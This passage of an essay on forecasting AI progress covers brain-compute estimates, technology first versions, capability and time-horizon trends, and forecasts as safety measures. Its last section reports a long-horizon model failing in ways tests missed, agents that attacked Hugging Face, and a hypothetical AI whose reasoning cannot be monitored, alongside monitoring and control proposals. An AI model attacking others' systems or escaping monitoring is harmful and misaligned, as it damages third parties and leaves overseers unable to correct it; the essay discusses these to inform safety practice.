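To estimate what AI would need for tasks it still can't do, Erdil starts from the resources the brain uses. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds to age 30. He argues that this much training compute should be enough for any cognitive task people can do, given a good enough learning algorithm and as much data as a person takes in. Marin's largest model used about 2.5 times that much compute, so if Erdil's estimate is right, the main thing missing is a good enough algorithm.

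He then estimates how likely developers are to find that algorithm by 2030. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that its search took much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Erdil thinks AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and that this total will grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. He assumes that the computation needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between the current total and 10⁴⁵. The chance of success is then

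log(growth) / log(upper limit ÷ total so far).

The table varies his assumptions. Its first two rows use the ends of his range for the total so far.

| Total so far (FLOP) | Upper limit (FLOP) | Growth by 2030 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000 times | 16% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 100 times | 13% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 1,000 times | 30% |
| 10³⁰ | 10³⁵ | 1,000 times | 60% |

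Erdil's own figure is around 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on the upper limit but barely on the total so far, which is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. He took the upper limit from physics, and it is a poor guide to how much computation human researchers need. People can reason about algorithms instead of trying variations blindly, which would favour the lower rows. But the calculation assumes that discoveries come from more computation. If researchers also need new ideas or kinds of data that computation can't supply, even 13% could be too high.

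Erdil expects the true probability to be well above 10%, though he doesn't say how far above, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run a system. His method also lacks the track record that he demands of extrapolation. Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast with this method in 1999. He combined an estimate of the brain's computation with the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029, and that date has not arrived.

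The brain argument is more useful for judging whether a task is possible, and perhaps for predicting which tasks AI will master first. Erdil expects AI to succeed early at tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. He therefore expects scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement. An influential 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist language models, so Erdil's prediction could turn out to be wrong.

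### How new technologies begin

If another design does take over, it may look unimpressive at first. Rick Korzekwa observes in a post for AI Impacts that the first version of a major technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. He suggests that inventors reach a milestone sooner if they neglect everything it does not require.

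Improvement then tends to be fast. From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. That is about a billionfold increase in 15 years, compared with less than threefold at the old rate. Nothing about the first laser suggested this growth, since its spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

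Korzekwa also found that experts usually disagreed about which method would work until somebody succeeded. For example, few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. But experts also argue about methods that never succeed, so the current dispute about language models is not evidence that advanced AI is near or that it is far away.

Korzekwa has not tested these patterns rigorously, and thinks there is about an even chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his examples come from an earlier search for sudden jumps in technology, which favoured inventions with clear measures of progress. When a commenter pointed out this bias, he replied that the objection was basically right and that transformative AI might have no clear first version. His examples are also technologies that eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often a poor first version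 leads to a good one.

Some successful technologies are also exceptions. The first nuclear weapon was immediately useful to its makers because the Manhattan Project solved many practical problems before testing a device. Korzekwa warns that a multi-billion-dollar government effort could likewise produce an AI system that is dangerous from the start. Computer hardware is a different kind of exception. It improved very smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology, which suggests that a trend can sometimes continue after the designs behind it are replaced.

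### Trends across many designs

Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Erdil's essay, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The change came around the time reasoning models arrived. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the faster pace has held.

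A forecaster who extended the old trend for two years from April 2024 would have predicted a rise of 16 points instead of about 30. But a forecaster who used the new trend would have done well without knowing which changes to architecture, training or software would sustain it. The trend includes the effects of all these changes, while a forecast based on one model cannot include changes its developers have not yet thought of. However, a point on the index doesn't correspond to any particular task.

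METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete measure. A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Toner and colleagues consider the trend in time horizons unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because it has been fairly steady. They caution that most tests underrepresent "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, need a lot of context or involve other people.

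Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast progress in 2026. On 14 January, the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Recent progress might have been faster, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

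In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was about twice that, and ten months remained. She concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. That would require it to double about every three and a quarter months.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers about two years of progress at the long-run rate, and its lower end is barely above the estimate for the previous model. METR's tests included only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the lengths of the longest tasks were often guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called measurements above 16 hours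 unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's original median therefore looks too low, but METR's tests can't show by how much.

Longer tasks might not solve the problem, because the time a task would take one person may stop measuring its difficulty. A team can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging. Cotra compares some long projects to a school test of 100 questions, which is 100 short tasks. If AI systems could handle pieces of about 80 hours and coordinate the work, they might complete much longer projects with little further improvement, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this would fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. One of her colleagues suggests measuring how long a large team would take instead.

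The pace may also change if AI takes over more of the research. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous but did nothing for the other 20%, research would go only five times as fast. Toner and colleagues describe this possibility and others, including that each advance speeds up the next and that researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do. According to Mint, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Such advances would make it riskier to assume that the present design or trend will continue.

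### Forecasts as a safety measure

Before a large training run, a developer can forecast the loss, choose the hyperparameters and estimate scores on tasks that smaller models sometimes complete. During the run, it can compare the loss with the forecast and test snapshots of the model. But the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it does with tools over hours or days of work.

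Those tests can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and released internally on a limited basis. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

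OpenAI also uses small runs to prepare for large ones. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that it wanted to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would act as intended. Small runs can reveal faults in the safeguards, but the good results for predicting loss don't show that a large model will behave like a small one, especially if it can do things the small one can't.

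In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a leading model. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

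Developers can't remove that difficulty by forecasting more carefully before they start. A safety case for training would need to state in advance which abilities the developer will test for, how often, and what result would stop the run. The word "continuing" in OpenAI's proposal would let developers update the case as they learn how the model behaves.

Stopping a run may not be enough if the design makes the model hard to supervise. *Brainstorm of things*, a list from 2017, imagines a team that has nearly built a very powerful AI and then finds that it can't monitor the system's reasoning without rebuilding or retraining large parts of it. The list is speculative, and its author warns that the examples are not representative. But software developers have often found it expensive to change a basic choice late in a project, so it makes sense to test, while a system is still small, whether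 people can monitor it.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that developers would not pass until they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and perplexity would be one of the measures used to define that limit. Developers can forecast perplexity before training, so they would know roughly whether a planned model would cross the limit. They would need a safety margin, since even a small error in the predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Companies would also have to agree on a test text, because they now use different ones.

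A limit on perplexity would still do little to control the reinforcement-learning runs that OpenAI's September proposal was about, because that training can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. For those runs, developers would have to rely on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside the perplexity limit.
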